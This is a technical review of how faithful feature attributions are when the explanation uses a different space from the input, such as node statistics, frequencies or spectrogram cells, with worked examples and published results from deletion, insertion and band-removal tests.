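1. Find the nodes whose embeddings are most similar to $z_v$ and those whose embeddings are least similar.
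2. Describe these nodes by their attributes, by statistics such as degree and clustering, and by how close they are to $v$ in the graph.
3. Fit a linear model $g$ that predicts the similarity of the embeddings from this description $h_{v,u}$, by minimising

$$\sum_{u} \big( \mathrm{sim}(z_v, z_u) - g(h_{v,u}) \big)^2.$$

4. Use the coefficients of $g$ as importance scores.

In the printed definition, $h_{v,u}$ contains the attributes and statistics of $v$. These are the same in every comparison, so the linear model could learn nothing from them. The program presumably uses the other node's values or the differences between the two nodes' values.

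Papanikou and Pitoura tested the method on an artificial graph with house shapes attached to a random network. For nodes in the houses, local properties such as degree and the number of triangles mattered most. For the other nodes, the explanation relied almost entirely on a statistic derived from personalised PageRank, in which a random walker returns to the same node whenever it jumps. The statistic measures how unevenly the walker's time is spread over the graph. The two groups received different explanations for all five embedding methods, as the researchers had expected.

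Results on real data were more varied. On CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers, statistics of the neighbourhood ranked above the words in the papers. On a protein network, biological attributes mattered more. The ranking also depends on which properties the description includes. When Papanikou and Pitoura added the distance between nodes to the description for Cora, another citation network, it became one of the most important properties for every embedding method. Without it, the linear model attributed its importance to other properties.

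The linear model is a surrogate, so its errors matter. It predicts similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. On Cora, its mean squared error for embeddings trained without labels was 0.04 to 0.07, a typical error of 0.2 to 0.26. On the protein network, the mean squared error reached 0.86 for one type of embedding, a typical error of 0.93. Always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of at most 1, so the linear model's coefficients are little help in explaining that embedding.

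A small error does not guarantee meaningful coefficients either. Cora's papers have 1,433 word attributes, but each explanation is fitted to about 250 comparisons, a tenth of the 2,485 nodes. With more coefficients than comparisons, infinitely many linear models fit the data equally well, and the software returns one of them. Papanikou and Pitoura also tried versions that penalise large coefficients, which had similar errors but could still give different explanations.

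To check that important features affect the model's predictions, they removed node attributes in order of importance and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Their method did as well as or better than four others in most cases, but they ran this test on a version that uses only attributes. The explanation's new claim, that statistics shape the embeddings, remains untested, and the four-node example shows why it is difficult to test.

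### Correlated statistics

Node statistics are often correlated. Shafi and colleagues started with 15 and kept seven because some were highly correlated. In Sharman and Hassini's Twitter graphs, log degree and log triangle count had a correlation of 0.98. When they gave the network more statistics, the best rule for high-scoring nodes changed from one about degree to one about triangle count. The two rules select nearly the same nodes, so the change does not necessarily mean that the network had a new strategy.

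Dropping correlated statistics makes an explanation shorter and more stable, but it does not show which of them the model uses. If an explanation includes degree but omits triangle count, a high score for degree may reflect either one. Reporting such statistics as a group would be more accurate.

The overlap between statistics also varies by dataset. In the benchmark graphs, the correlation between degree and the spread of the neighbours' degrees was only 0.04, so the change of rule there probably reflects new information. A list of statistics chosen for one dataset may therefore not suit another.

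Correlation can also understate the overlap, because a network can compute one statistic from another by using the graph's edges. Xie and Ying trained networks to predict one statistic from another, with the values sorted into six classes. Given the same number for every node of Cora, GIN still predicted degree with 100% accuracy. GIN adds up the messages from a node's neighbours, so if every neighbour sends the same number, the sum depends only on how many neighbours there are. GAT, which computes a weighted average, reached only 20%.

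When a probe finds node degree in GIN's states, the result may reflect only how the network sums messages. The states would encode degree even if it were irrelevant to the task.

### Present or used?

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues argue that a property is probably relevant to the task if a simple probe can predict it. The results for triangles and degree give reasons to doubt this. A probe shows that the hidden states contain information, but an explanation of a prediction has to show that the network uses it. Three kinds of test can help to show this, although none of the four studies applied them to node statistics.

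A control task checks the probe itself. Researchers shuffle a statistic's values among the graphs, which removes any connection to the structure, and train the same probe on the shuffled values. If the probe still fits well, it is flexible enough to memorise its training data, and its original score means little. Measuring $R^2$ on new graphs also guards against this. A related check is to probe a network with random, untrained weights. If degree is equally easy to predict there, training did not put it into the states. The network may still not use a statistic that passes these checks.

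Ablation tests use more directly. Suppose a probe predicts degree from a hidden state $h$ by multiplying it by a list of weights $w$. Researchers can remove this direction from the state,

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top} h}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \, w,$$

and run the remaining layers on $h'$. If the state is $(3, 1)$ and the probe reads degree from the first number, $h'$ is $(0, 1)$. A network whose output is twice the second number still returns 2, so it did not use that direction. A network that subtracts the second number from the first changes its output from 2 to −1.

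Removing the direction for degree also removes most of the information about any statistic closely correlated with it, such as triangles in the Twitter graphs. GIN can also recompute degree from the edges at any later layer, so removing the direction at one layer may have little effect even if the network relies on degree. Researchers would have to remove it after every layer.

Rewiring changes the graph instead of the hidden states, while holding each node's degree (its number of neighbours) constant. A program picks two edges, say A–B and D–E, and replaces them with A–D and B–E. If A–B belongs to one triangle and D–E to another, the swap turns the two triangles into a ring of six nodes. Every node still has degree 2, but its clustering coefficient falls from 1 to 0 and its betweenness rises from 0 to 2.

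If the output changes after such a swap, degree alone cannot explain the prediction. The change could still come from clustering, betweenness or another property that the swap changed. If the output stays the same, it did not depend on the differences between these two graphs. This happens with a message-passing network that starts with identical features at all nodes. Every node in both graphs receives two identical messages at every layer, so the network cannot distinguish the triangles from the ring. An explanation that attributes its outputs on these graphs to clustering would be wrong, even if clustering correlates strongly with its outputs on other data.

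Rewiring works best on large graphs, where there are many possible swaps. In a molecule, a swap can create bonds that chemistry does not allow, and the model's response to an impossible molecule may be uninformative. Holding more statistics constant narrows down the cause of a change but leaves fewer graphs to compare. In the four-node example, fixing the degrees alone leaves no other graph to compare, because only edges A–B and C–D have no node in common, and both ways of swapping them would require an edge that already exists.

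## What faithfulness means when the spaces differ

People who ask if an explanation is faithful want to know more than whether a network uses a feature. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use proxy measures, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

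Terminology adds to the difficulty. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that papers use one term for different properties and different terms for the same property. For example, "completeness" usually concerns the sum of the scores, but in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) it means that a description contains enough information to recover the output.

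### Four claims

When the explanation and the input are in different spaces, "faithful" can stand for any of four claims.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | The rewritten model gives the same output for $T(x)$ as the original gives for $x$ | One input for which the outputs differ |
| Predicted changes | The scores predict how the output responds to changes in the explanation space | A change with a different effect from the one predicted |
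| Imitation | A surrogate gives nearly the same outputs as the model | Inputs on which the two differ by more than the stated error |
| Mechanism | The network computes the named feature internally and uses it | Internal states without the feature, or a prediction that survives its removal from all of them |

Equal outputs is a claim about how researchers rewrote the model, so it can be true before anyone has computed a score.

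The claim about predicted changes concerns the scores, but a score predicts something only if the explanation specifies the change being made. A score of 0.3 for 440 Hz could mean that removing this frequency from the recording lowers the output by 0.3. If the score is a Shapley value, it means that adding the frequency to a random selection of others raises the output by 0.3 on average. Under either meaning, the score doesn't predict how the output changes when the frequency gets louder.

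Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only the scores from certain attribution methods may do no better than guessing how the output responds when a feature changes. The result covers integrated gradients, Shapley values and every other method that satisfies the completeness and linearity conditions.

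For example, suppose a model's output depends on the strength $r$ of one frequency as $f(r) = 1 - |r - 1|$, with silence as the baseline. The output rises from 0 at silence to 1 at $r = 1$, then falls back to 0 at $r = 2$. At $r = 1.5$ the frequency scores 0.5 even though making it louder lowers the output, and at $r = 2$ it scores 0 even though making it quieter raises the output. The theorem is about the worst case in a large class of models, so it does not show that the scores mislead for a particular network. For linear models, they are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and answering it by running the model on many altered inputs.

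Jacovi and Goldberg use "fidelity" for the degree to which a surrogate reproduces the model's decisions. Even perfect fidelity does not establish how the model reaches them. For instance, in the artificial graphs made of trees, grids and houses, counting squares leads to the same labels as subtracting the number of nodes from the number of edges.

Scores can also predict changes well without revealing the mechanism. A heart-rate network could measure the time between pulse peaks and contain no filter tuned to any frequency. A high score for the heartbeat's frequency would still correctly predict that removing that frequency ruins the estimate. Kechris and colleagues could check the mechanism of their two-filter network because they had built it by hand, and they caution that their method alone cannot prove how a model behaves. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of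 Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use the term concept detection for a weaker question, whether a network's internal states retain information about a concept, which is all that probes test.

### The argument from equal outputs

Papers on invertible transforms often suggest that an explanation of the rewritten model is necessarily faithful to the original. Kechris and colleagues write that integrated gradients in the two spaces "explain the exact same functionality", because $f(x)$ and $f(T^{-1}(z))$ are equivalent. Rezaei and Liu describe their wrapped model as functionally the same as the original.

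Part of this argument is sound. If halving one frequency coefficient lowers the output of $g = f \circ T^{-1}$ by 0.2, then giving $f$ the recording with that same change also lowers its output by 0.2. After the inverse transform, $g$ runs the same network as $f$ with the same weights. An explanation that is faithful to $g$ is therefore faithful to $f$.

But equal outputs are no evidence that the scores are faithful to $g$. Singh and colleagues note that when the transform is exactly invertible, the result is only as good as the attribution method. That method needs a function, coordinates and often a baseline, and changing the coordinates or the baseline can change the scores even when the function stays the same.

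In the simpler case, the scores differ only because the baselines do. Suppose a model returns the temperature in degrees Celsius, and the temperature is 20 °C (68 °F). With a baseline of 0 °C, the temperature has a score of 20. If the explanation uses Fahrenheit with a baseline of 0 °F, the score is 37.8, because 0 °F is −17.8 °C. Both scores satisfy completeness. Converting the original baseline to 32 °F restores the score of 20.

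*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) formally requires that a feature's attribution not depend on its units or zero point. Gradient × input violates this requirement because it multiplies the slope by the raw value, which gives 37.8 for the Fahrenheit version regardless of the intended baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found the same failure on images. Adding a constant to every input changed the gradient × input heatmap, even though a second network compensated for the shift.

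This requirement applies to one feature at a time, so it doesn't cover the Fourier transform, which mixes all the samples so that no frequency corresponds to a single sample. Even with the baseline converted correctly, the samples and the frequencies get different lists of scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common rule that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The rule makes sense only within one feature space. Applied across spaces, it would make integrated gradients unfaithful as soon as someone explained $f$ over time and $g$ over frequencies. When both are explained over frequencies, two networks that compute the same function of a recording receive the same integrated gradients, because the Fourier transform does not depend on the network.

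Learned feature spaces lack this protection. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) scores genetic variants in a learned embedding space and acknowledges that networks with identical outputs but different embeddings can receive different attributions.

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually the wrong question, because the methods rest on different assumptions. The same is true of attribution maps in two feature spaces, so it is more useful to ask what a reader can learn about the model from each one.

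### A detector that reads one sample

Suppose a detector receives eight samples, $x_0$ to $x_7$, and returns $x_3$. The input is an impulse, with a 1 at sample 3 and zeros elsewhere, so the output is 1. With silence as the baseline, the time map gives sample 3 a score of 1 and the other samples 0.

An impulse contains all eight frequencies at the same amplitude, $1/\sqrt 8$, with phases that make every wave peak at sample 3. Wave $k$ therefore contributes

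$$a_{k3} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 8} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt 8} \cos 0 = \frac{1}{8}$$

to that sample, and the frequency map consists of eight scores of 1/8.

Both maps are complete and predict deletions exactly, since removing sample 3 lowers the output by 1 and removing any set of frequencies lowers it by 1/8 per frequency. But only the time map is informative, because a reader who sees eight equal frequency scores cannot tell that the detector reads a single sample.

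This one input does not show the time map's advantage, however. Integrated gradients would give the whole output to the only feature present, whatever the model, as with the single waves given to the two-filter network. A detector that sums the squares of all eight samples has exactly the same two maps for this impulse, although it ignores position. More inputs are needed to tell the detectors apart. The table compares the detector that reads sample 3 with one that averages all eight samples.

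| Input | Reads sample 3: time | Reads sample 3: frequency | Averages: time | Averages: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse at sample 3 | 1 on sample 3 | 1/8 on each frequency | 1/8 on sample 3 | 1/8 on frequency zero |
| Impulse at sample 4 | all 0 | six scores that cancel | 1/8 on sample 4 | 1/8 on frequency zero |
| All samples equal to 1 | 1 on sample 3 | 1 on frequency zero | 1/8 on each sample | 1 on frequency zero |

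For the detector that reads sample 3, the time map never gives credit to any other sample, while the frequency map changes completely from one input to the next. When this detector's input is the constant signal, the frequency map is as sparse as the time map, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that the detector uses the average level. For the averaging detector, the frequency map is the stable one. The better space depends on the model, and one map of one input is not enough to identify that space.

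A third space would need to do better by the same criteria. Its scores should concentrate on the same few features across varied inputs, including inputs that contain many of its features. Changing those few features should have the predicted effect, and changing the others should have almost no effect.

Haar wavelets fail this test for the detector that reads sample 3. The impulse at sample 3 gives scores of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 on four wavelet features, and the constant signal gives a score of 1 on the average alone. But Haar wavelets would be the best choice for a detector that returns $x_2 - x_3$, because one wavelet feature measures exactly this difference and receives the whole score for every input. If the features are time samples instead, the constant signal gives scores of 1 on sample 2 and −1 on sample 3, which cancel.

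Stability is not enough either. For a linear model, we can choose coordinates so that the first is the model's output. That coordinate would receive the whole score for every input and pass every test of predicted changes, but it would explain nothing. The features must therefore also have a meaning that readers can understand without running the model, such as "the difference between two neighbouring samples".

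### The strongest claim for each kind of mapping

What researchers can claim depends on how much of the input the mapping keeps.

| Mapping | Strongest claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible transform | Changing these features of this input changes the output by this amount | The explanation specifies the change and, if there are several inverses, which one it uses |
| Invertible transform with a residual | The same, with this residual fixed | The rebuilt input still has the edited description |
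| Masks over parts | Removing these parts changes the output by this amount | The claim holds for one division into parts and one fill value |
| Pattern discovery | Inserting this pattern changes the output by this amount on average | Researchers have inserted it, and the claim holds for the backgrounds they used |
| One-way summary | The summary predicts the output with this error | The claim holds for inputs like those in the sample |

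These are upper limits, and a researcher can reach them only by making the changes and measuring the outputs. For example, a correlation between a node statistic and the output supports a prediction, but not a claim about the effect of changing the statistic. None of the five mappings supports a claim about the mechanism without evidence from inside the network.

Learned dictionaries rebuild their input only approximately, so even equal outputs becomes a matter of degree. Kůr and colleagues give a bound for dictionaries that rebuild a network's internal state. If the typical error in the rebuilt state is $\varepsilon$, and the remaining layers magnify any change in that state by at most a factor of $L$, then

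$$\text{typical error in the output} \le L \varepsilon,$$

where "typical" means the root mean square over inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 20$, the original and rebuilt outputs differ by at most 0.2. In a deep network $L$ can be so large that the bound is of little use, and it is easier to run both versions and compare them. The scores describe the rebuilt prediction, so this difference belongs in the explanation.

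### How much a description leaves out

A mapping can give several inputs the same description even when the model gives them different outputs. For example, a model that counts triangles returns 0 for a ring of six nodes and 2 for two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has degree 2, so an explanation based on degree alone cannot account for the difference.

The spread of outputs among inputs with the same description measures what the description leaves out. For random inputs $X$ from the data, it is

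$$S = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \mid T(X)\big)\big]}.$$

To see why this is the right quantity, let $m(z)$ be the average output among inputs with description $z$, and let $\eta$ be any rule that predicts the output from the description. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - \eta(T(X)))^2\big] = S^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(m(T(X)) - \eta(T(X)))^2\big].$$

The last term is zero if the rule predicts the average $m(z)$ and positive otherwise, so $S$ is the smallest typical error that any rule can achieve. Kůr and colleagues define this error for descriptions computed from a network's internal states and call it the model completeness error.

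A DNA model might respond to two motifs and the distance between them, while the explanation lists the motifs without their positions.

| Description | Share of sequences | Outputs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both motifs | 25% | 1 if close together, 0.2 if far apart, equally often | 0.4 |
| One motif or neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |

The average variance is $0.25 \cdot 0.4^2 = 0.04$, so $S = 0.2$. The total variance of the outputs is 0.1075, so the list of motifs leaves 37% of the variation unexplained. The list is sufficient for three-quarters of the sequences and poor for the rest, so an explanation of one sequence should give the spread for that sequence's description rather than the overall figure.

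*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes a similar measure for classifiers. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation receives the same predicted class. If outputs above 0.5 count as "active" in the DNA example, consistency is ½ for sequences with both motifs and 1 for the others, or 0.875 overall.

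Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because inputs with the same scores have the same output. This guarantee is weak, since the scores add up to the output even if they are on the wrong features. The spread in outputs measures what the features leave out only if it is calculated from the description without the scores.

Estimating the spread requires several inputs with the same description. We can create them by shuffling the phases of a sound while keeping its amplitudes, or by rewiring a graph while keeping its degrees. If the new inputs are unlike real data, the model may respond erratically and the estimated spread will be too large. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that their measure also depends on the data, so we need to estimate it again for each new setting. Another option is to train a flexible model to predict the outputs from the descriptions. Its error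 on new inputs gives an upper limit for $S$.

None of the four studies of node statistics described above measures this spread directly. Measuring it would show the most that a list of statistics could explain. Node statistics are often correlated, so even a small spread would not show which of them the model uses.

The spread applies to residuals too. For the network that distinguishes two tones with the same envelope, the spread is ½ if the tones are equally common.

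### Agreement with experts

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and it can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for instance, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

They also show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. In their invented example, a program highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

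Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation or labels of what the model ought to use. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights match human annotators' highlights, and argues that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

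By this standard, a bearing network's agreement with engineers and a motif's match in a database are evidence of plausibility. They can support trust in the model only after other tests have shown that the explanation is faithful. If an explanation disagrees with experts, either the explanation or the model may be wrong.

The risk of mistaking a familiar explanation for a faithful one is greater in a transformed space, because an expert usually chooses the features. A map over frequencies can assign importance only to frequencies, so it will look familiar to an engineer even if the model detects the shape of a single pulse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check counts only if it could refute the explanation. Recognising the units on the axis is not such a check.

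### Can clarity justify a loss of faithfulness?

Sparsity is also separate from faithfulness. Rezaei and Liu assume that sparser explanations are easier to interpret, but their results show that sparse explanations can miss features the model relies on. For spoken digits, LIME selected only a few features in most cases. Setting them to zero changed the predicted class in 0% of recordings when the explanation was over time and 34% when it was over frequencies, compared with 88% and 97% for DeepLIFT. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, because the test removes every feature with a non-negligible score, so it removes more of the signal when a map is dense.

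Changing coordinates can make an explanation clearer without making it less faithful, as the wavelet feature for $x_2 - x_3$ shows. There is a trade-off when the explanation leaves something out. Subhash and colleagues describe a tension between capturing a model's decision process and keeping the explanation simple, and argue that the right balance depends on how the explanation will be used. A loan applicant needs a short list on which every item would change the decision. A scientist studying proteins may accept some false leads in a longer list to avoid missing a discovery.

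Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because every explanation is an approximation. They call for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

An explanation can therefore leave out detail for clarity, provided everything it includes is correct and it states how much it omits. That means reporting the spread for a list of motifs and the residual's score for an envelope spectrum.

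Without this information, a reader may not notice how grouping values changes an explanation. When Hwang and colleagues grouped ages into intervals, age fell from first to fifth place. The scores before and after grouping both added up to the same decision, so a reader who checked the sums would have found nothing wrong with either explanation.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated the experiment with a fixed model, 120 people and six ways of grouping ages. Depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in age's SHAP score without a change in the predicted class. A change counted as large if it exceeded almost all the changes from rerunning SHAP with different random samples. The ranking of features hardly changed, however, so the four-place drop that Hwang and colleagues reported may not be typical.

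Patel also proved that grouping ages for SHAP is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person whose age has been replaced, compared with others whose ages have been replaced in the same way. In one grouping, everyone in the oldest group, ages 44 to 90, becomes 67. A 45-year-old applicant then receives scores that are correct for a 67-year-old, and needs to know that.

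## Testing explanations in a transformed space

The deletion and insertion tests described for the heart-rate network also work for classifiers. If the scores are right, the probability of the class should fall quickly as a program deletes features from highest score to lowest, and rise quickly as it adds them to an empty input in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

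### Samples, frequencies and cells

Vielhaben and colleagues extended both tests to frequencies and spectrogram cells, using a network that classifies AudioMNIST digits. They deleted a sample by setting it to zero, and a frequency or cell by setting its amplitude to zero and transforming the result back into a waveform, on which they ran the network. They then plotted the probability of the correct digit against the share of features changed, where 100% is 8,000 samples, 4,000 frequencies or 40,000 cells.

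Using shares puts the curves on the same axis but does not make their areas comparable. The earlier detector that receives eight samples and returns $x_3$ shows why. Its time map and frequency map for an impulse at sample 3 both predict every deletion exactly, but their results differ widely:

| Map | Output after deleting one feature | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
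| Frequency | 7/8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The difference arises because the detector depends on a single sample but on all frequencies equally. A comparison between spaces therefore reflects both the quality of the explanation and how concentrated the model's reliance is in each space. Comparing two explanation methods within one space avoids this problem.

### Results on AudioMNIST

These are the areas that Vielhaben and colleagues reported in their 2023 preprint. The journal *Pattern Recognition* published their study in 2024.

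| Method | Insertion: frequency | Insertion: time | Insertion: both | Deletion: frequency | Deletion: time | Deletion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradients | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Measured by insertion, time is the best space for LRP and the worst for integrated gradients. The network is the same in every row, but the ranking of the spaces changes with the attribution method, so these areas cannot show which kind of feature the network relies on most.

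The gap between LRP and integrated gradients over time (0.73 against 0.34) must come from the explanations, because the network and the features are the same. Over time and frequency, the gap is only 0.02. The gap may be larger over time because integrated gradients scatter high scores over isolated samples. Adding those samples to silence produces a series of clicks, whereas adding frequencies or cells produces smooth waves.

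Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that LRP is the most faithful method in every space, followed by integrated gradients, gradient × input and plain gradients. In their insertion results in the time domain, however, plain gradients come second. They warn that setting features to zero creates unnatural recordings, which may affect the network differently in each space. They therefore put more trust in the start of each curve, where few features have changed.

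Brüsch and colleagues later found that FreqRISE, their method based on random frequency masks, had the best deletion score over frequencies for both digits and gender. After they deleted the top 5% of frequencies, the average probability of the correct digit was 0.435. Deleting the top 5% of cells gave a similar value, 0.445, but the other methods reached lower values there, so the best method depended on the space. FreqRISE may have an advantage in such tests because it scores frequencies by setting them to zero, as the test does.

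Kechris and colleagues compared their cross-domain integrated gradients with FreqRISE and with inspection layers. Their method and integrated gradients with an inspection layer should agree over frequencies, but the reported scores for digits differ by 0.06, so smaller differences between studies probably mean little.

The ranking of spaces also depends on the network. In the test that Rezaei and Liu used to exclude irrelevant explanations, removing the features that DeepLIFT selected changed the predicted digit in these percentages of recordings for two networks:

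| Space | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 88 | 66 |
| Frequency | 97 | 83 |
| Time and frequency | 100 | 65 |
| Differences | 90 | 91 |
| Min-zero | 90 | 88 |

Time and frequency ranked first for one network and last for the other. Part of this difference may come from the test, which removes more of the signal when a map is dense.

### Removing equal amounts of signal

As in the heart-rate tests, deleting one frequency changes nearly every sample, while deleting a sample changes only that one. The size of the change is easier to compare in terms of energy, the sum of the squared values, which is the same in both spaces:

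$$\sum_n x_n^2 = \sum_k r_k^2.$$

Deleting a sample removes $x_n^2$ of the signal's energy, and deleting a frequency with its mirror image removes $2r_k^2$. In a one-second recording of a 440 Hz tone, a single frequency holds all the energy, while the loudest 1% of samples hold only 2% of it. Deleting the top 1% of frequencies would therefore silence the tone, but deleting the top 1% of samples would hardly change it.

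Within one feature space, a random control tests whether deleting the top-scoring frequencies has a larger effect than deleting random ones. Kechris and colleagues used this control for heart rate. But most frequencies hold little energy, so the top-scoring ones may have a larger effect only because they hold more. An equal-energy control deletes random frequencies until their total energy matches that of the top-scoring ones. If the top-scoring frequencies still have a larger effect, the scores contain information about the model beyond how much energy each frequency holds. A simpler check is to rank the frequencies by energy, without using the model, and see whether the explanation does better than this ranking.

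Deletions that remove equal energy can still affect the sound differently. Matching the energy of one loud frequency may require deleting hundreds of quiet ones, which can damage many parts of the sound at once. The type of damage also differs between spaces. Removing a tenth of the energy as samples leaves gaps, while removing a tenth as frequencies leaves a filtered sound, and the model's training data may have included only one of these.

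### Is zero a neutral value?

In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that deletion tests are more reliable when they delete frequencies. A pixel or a number in a word's representation has no value that clearly means "absent", but a frequency with zero power is absent. Since the waves in a Fourier transform are orthogonal, removing one leaves the others unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that deleting frequencies introduces no artefacts.

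The mathematics is right, but it applies equally to the samples of a waveform, which are also orthogonal coordinates, so setting one to zero leaves the others unchanged. Frequencies differ because a zero amplitude means that the frequency is missing, whereas a zero sample doesn't mean that the sound is missing, since a sound wave passes through zero many times per second. The model may still not treat an input with a missing frequency as neutral.

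Liu and colleagues also found that a vision transformer needed only 4% of an image's frequencies to classify 80% of the test images correctly. Photographs usually have most of their energy in a few low frequencies, so 4% of the frequencies can preserve much more than 4% of the picture, which may partly explain the result.

García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested how audio models respond to the material that replaces a masked sound. They used 1,100 clips from AudioSet, 50 from each of 22 classes, and three networks that recognise 527 kinds of sound. The networks were AST, a transformer, and two versions of PANNs, a convolutional network. AST and one version of PANNs were trained with SpecAugment, which sets parts of spectrograms to zero.

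The researchers replaced masked cells with zeros, with the clip's average strength at that frequency, or with random noise scaled to that average. When they replaced an entire clip, the networks still assigned the fill to a sound class. The table gives the top class for each fill and the average confidence.

| Fill | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence, 0.61 | Silence, 0.33 | Music, 0.19 |
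| Average | Mains hum, 0.69 | Buzzer, 0.22 | Sine wave, 0.51 |
| Noise | White noise, 0.47 | White noise, 0.34 | Static, 0.23 |

None of the fills was neutral. Zero power at every frequency is silence, and silence is one of the classes.

They then applied 9,600 random masks to each clip, each hiding parts of it, and compared the outputs with the straight line joining the outputs for the fully masked clip and the original. Suppose the scores for "dog" and "music" are $(0, 0)$ for the fully masked clip and $(4, 0)$ for the original. If a partly masked clip gives $(2, 2)$, the output has moved 2 along the line and 2 away from it. The movement away from the line is $2/\sqrt 8$, or 71%, of the total distance, and an explanation of the "dog" score leaves it out because only the "music" score changes in that direction.

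In the experiment, movement away from the line made up 41–53% of the total for AST and 67–77% for the two PANNs versions. These percentages overstate the effect of the fill, because masking can move the output off the line even with a perfectly neutral fill. For example, if a clip contains both a dog and music, masking only the dog lowers one score and not the other. The responses to fully masked clips show that the fill does have an effect.

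Training can make a fill less disruptive. With zeros as the fill, a measure of how much the off-line movement varied within each clip fell from 14.6 for PANNs trained without SpecAugment to 7.5 for PANNs trained with it. The measure changed little for the other two fills, as expected if the network had learned to ignore blank regions specifically.

How masks are sampled also matters, because off-line movement for both PANNs versions was greatest when about half of the clip remained. Random masks that keep each part with probability one half, like those in FreqRISE, fall mostly in this range. Kernel SHAP gives such masks less weight.

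García-Peguinho and colleagues did not use deletion scores to choose the best fill. They point out that these tests favour explanations computed with the same fill as the test. They also cite evidence that a model can infer the class from the shape of a mask. For example, if a map marks the rising tone of a siren, deleting those cells leaves a gap of the same shape. The model could recognise the siren from that gap, which would make the explanation look worse than it is.

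### Removing whole frequency bands

Removing a few wide bands avoids some of the difficulty of deleting thousands of separate frequencies. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, did this for a network that detects unusual machine sounds. They used 200 test recordings from each of 14 types of machine and divided the spectrum into five 1,600 Hz bands. For each recording, they compared the average score an explanation gave each band with the change in the anomaly score when they removed that band.

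The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated. The overall results were:

| Explanation method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.400 |

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, which also removes parts of the spectrogram and measures the change in the output. Occlusion's high correlation mainly shows that removing small patches and removing wide bands give similar rankings. The other three methods do not work this way, so their results are more informative. Grad-CAM's correlations ranged from −0.25 for a toy train to 0.92 for a toy car.

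The averages also need caution. Their description suggests that they calculated a correlation over five bands for each recording and then averaged with the Fisher transformation,

$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + \rho}{1 - \rho}.$$

With five bands and no ties, the highest correlation below 1 is 0.9. Occlusion's average of 0.976 for fans would therefore require many perfect matches, but $z$ is infinite when $\rho = 1$. The software must have capped or otherwise handled these values, and the averages depend on how.

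### Retraining after removal

A common objection to deletion tests is that a model may fail simply because it has never seen inputs with missing features. Retraining without those features removes this problem. Buck and colleagues retrained their detector after removing each band, and measured how often it ranked an unusual sound above a normal one (the area under the ROC curve, where chance is 50%). The development and evaluation sets contain different machines.

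| Band removed | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| 0–1,600 Hz | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,600–3,200 Hz | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 3,200–4,800 Hz | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| 4,800–6,400 Hz | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| 6,400–8,000 Hz | 76.8% | 69.0% |

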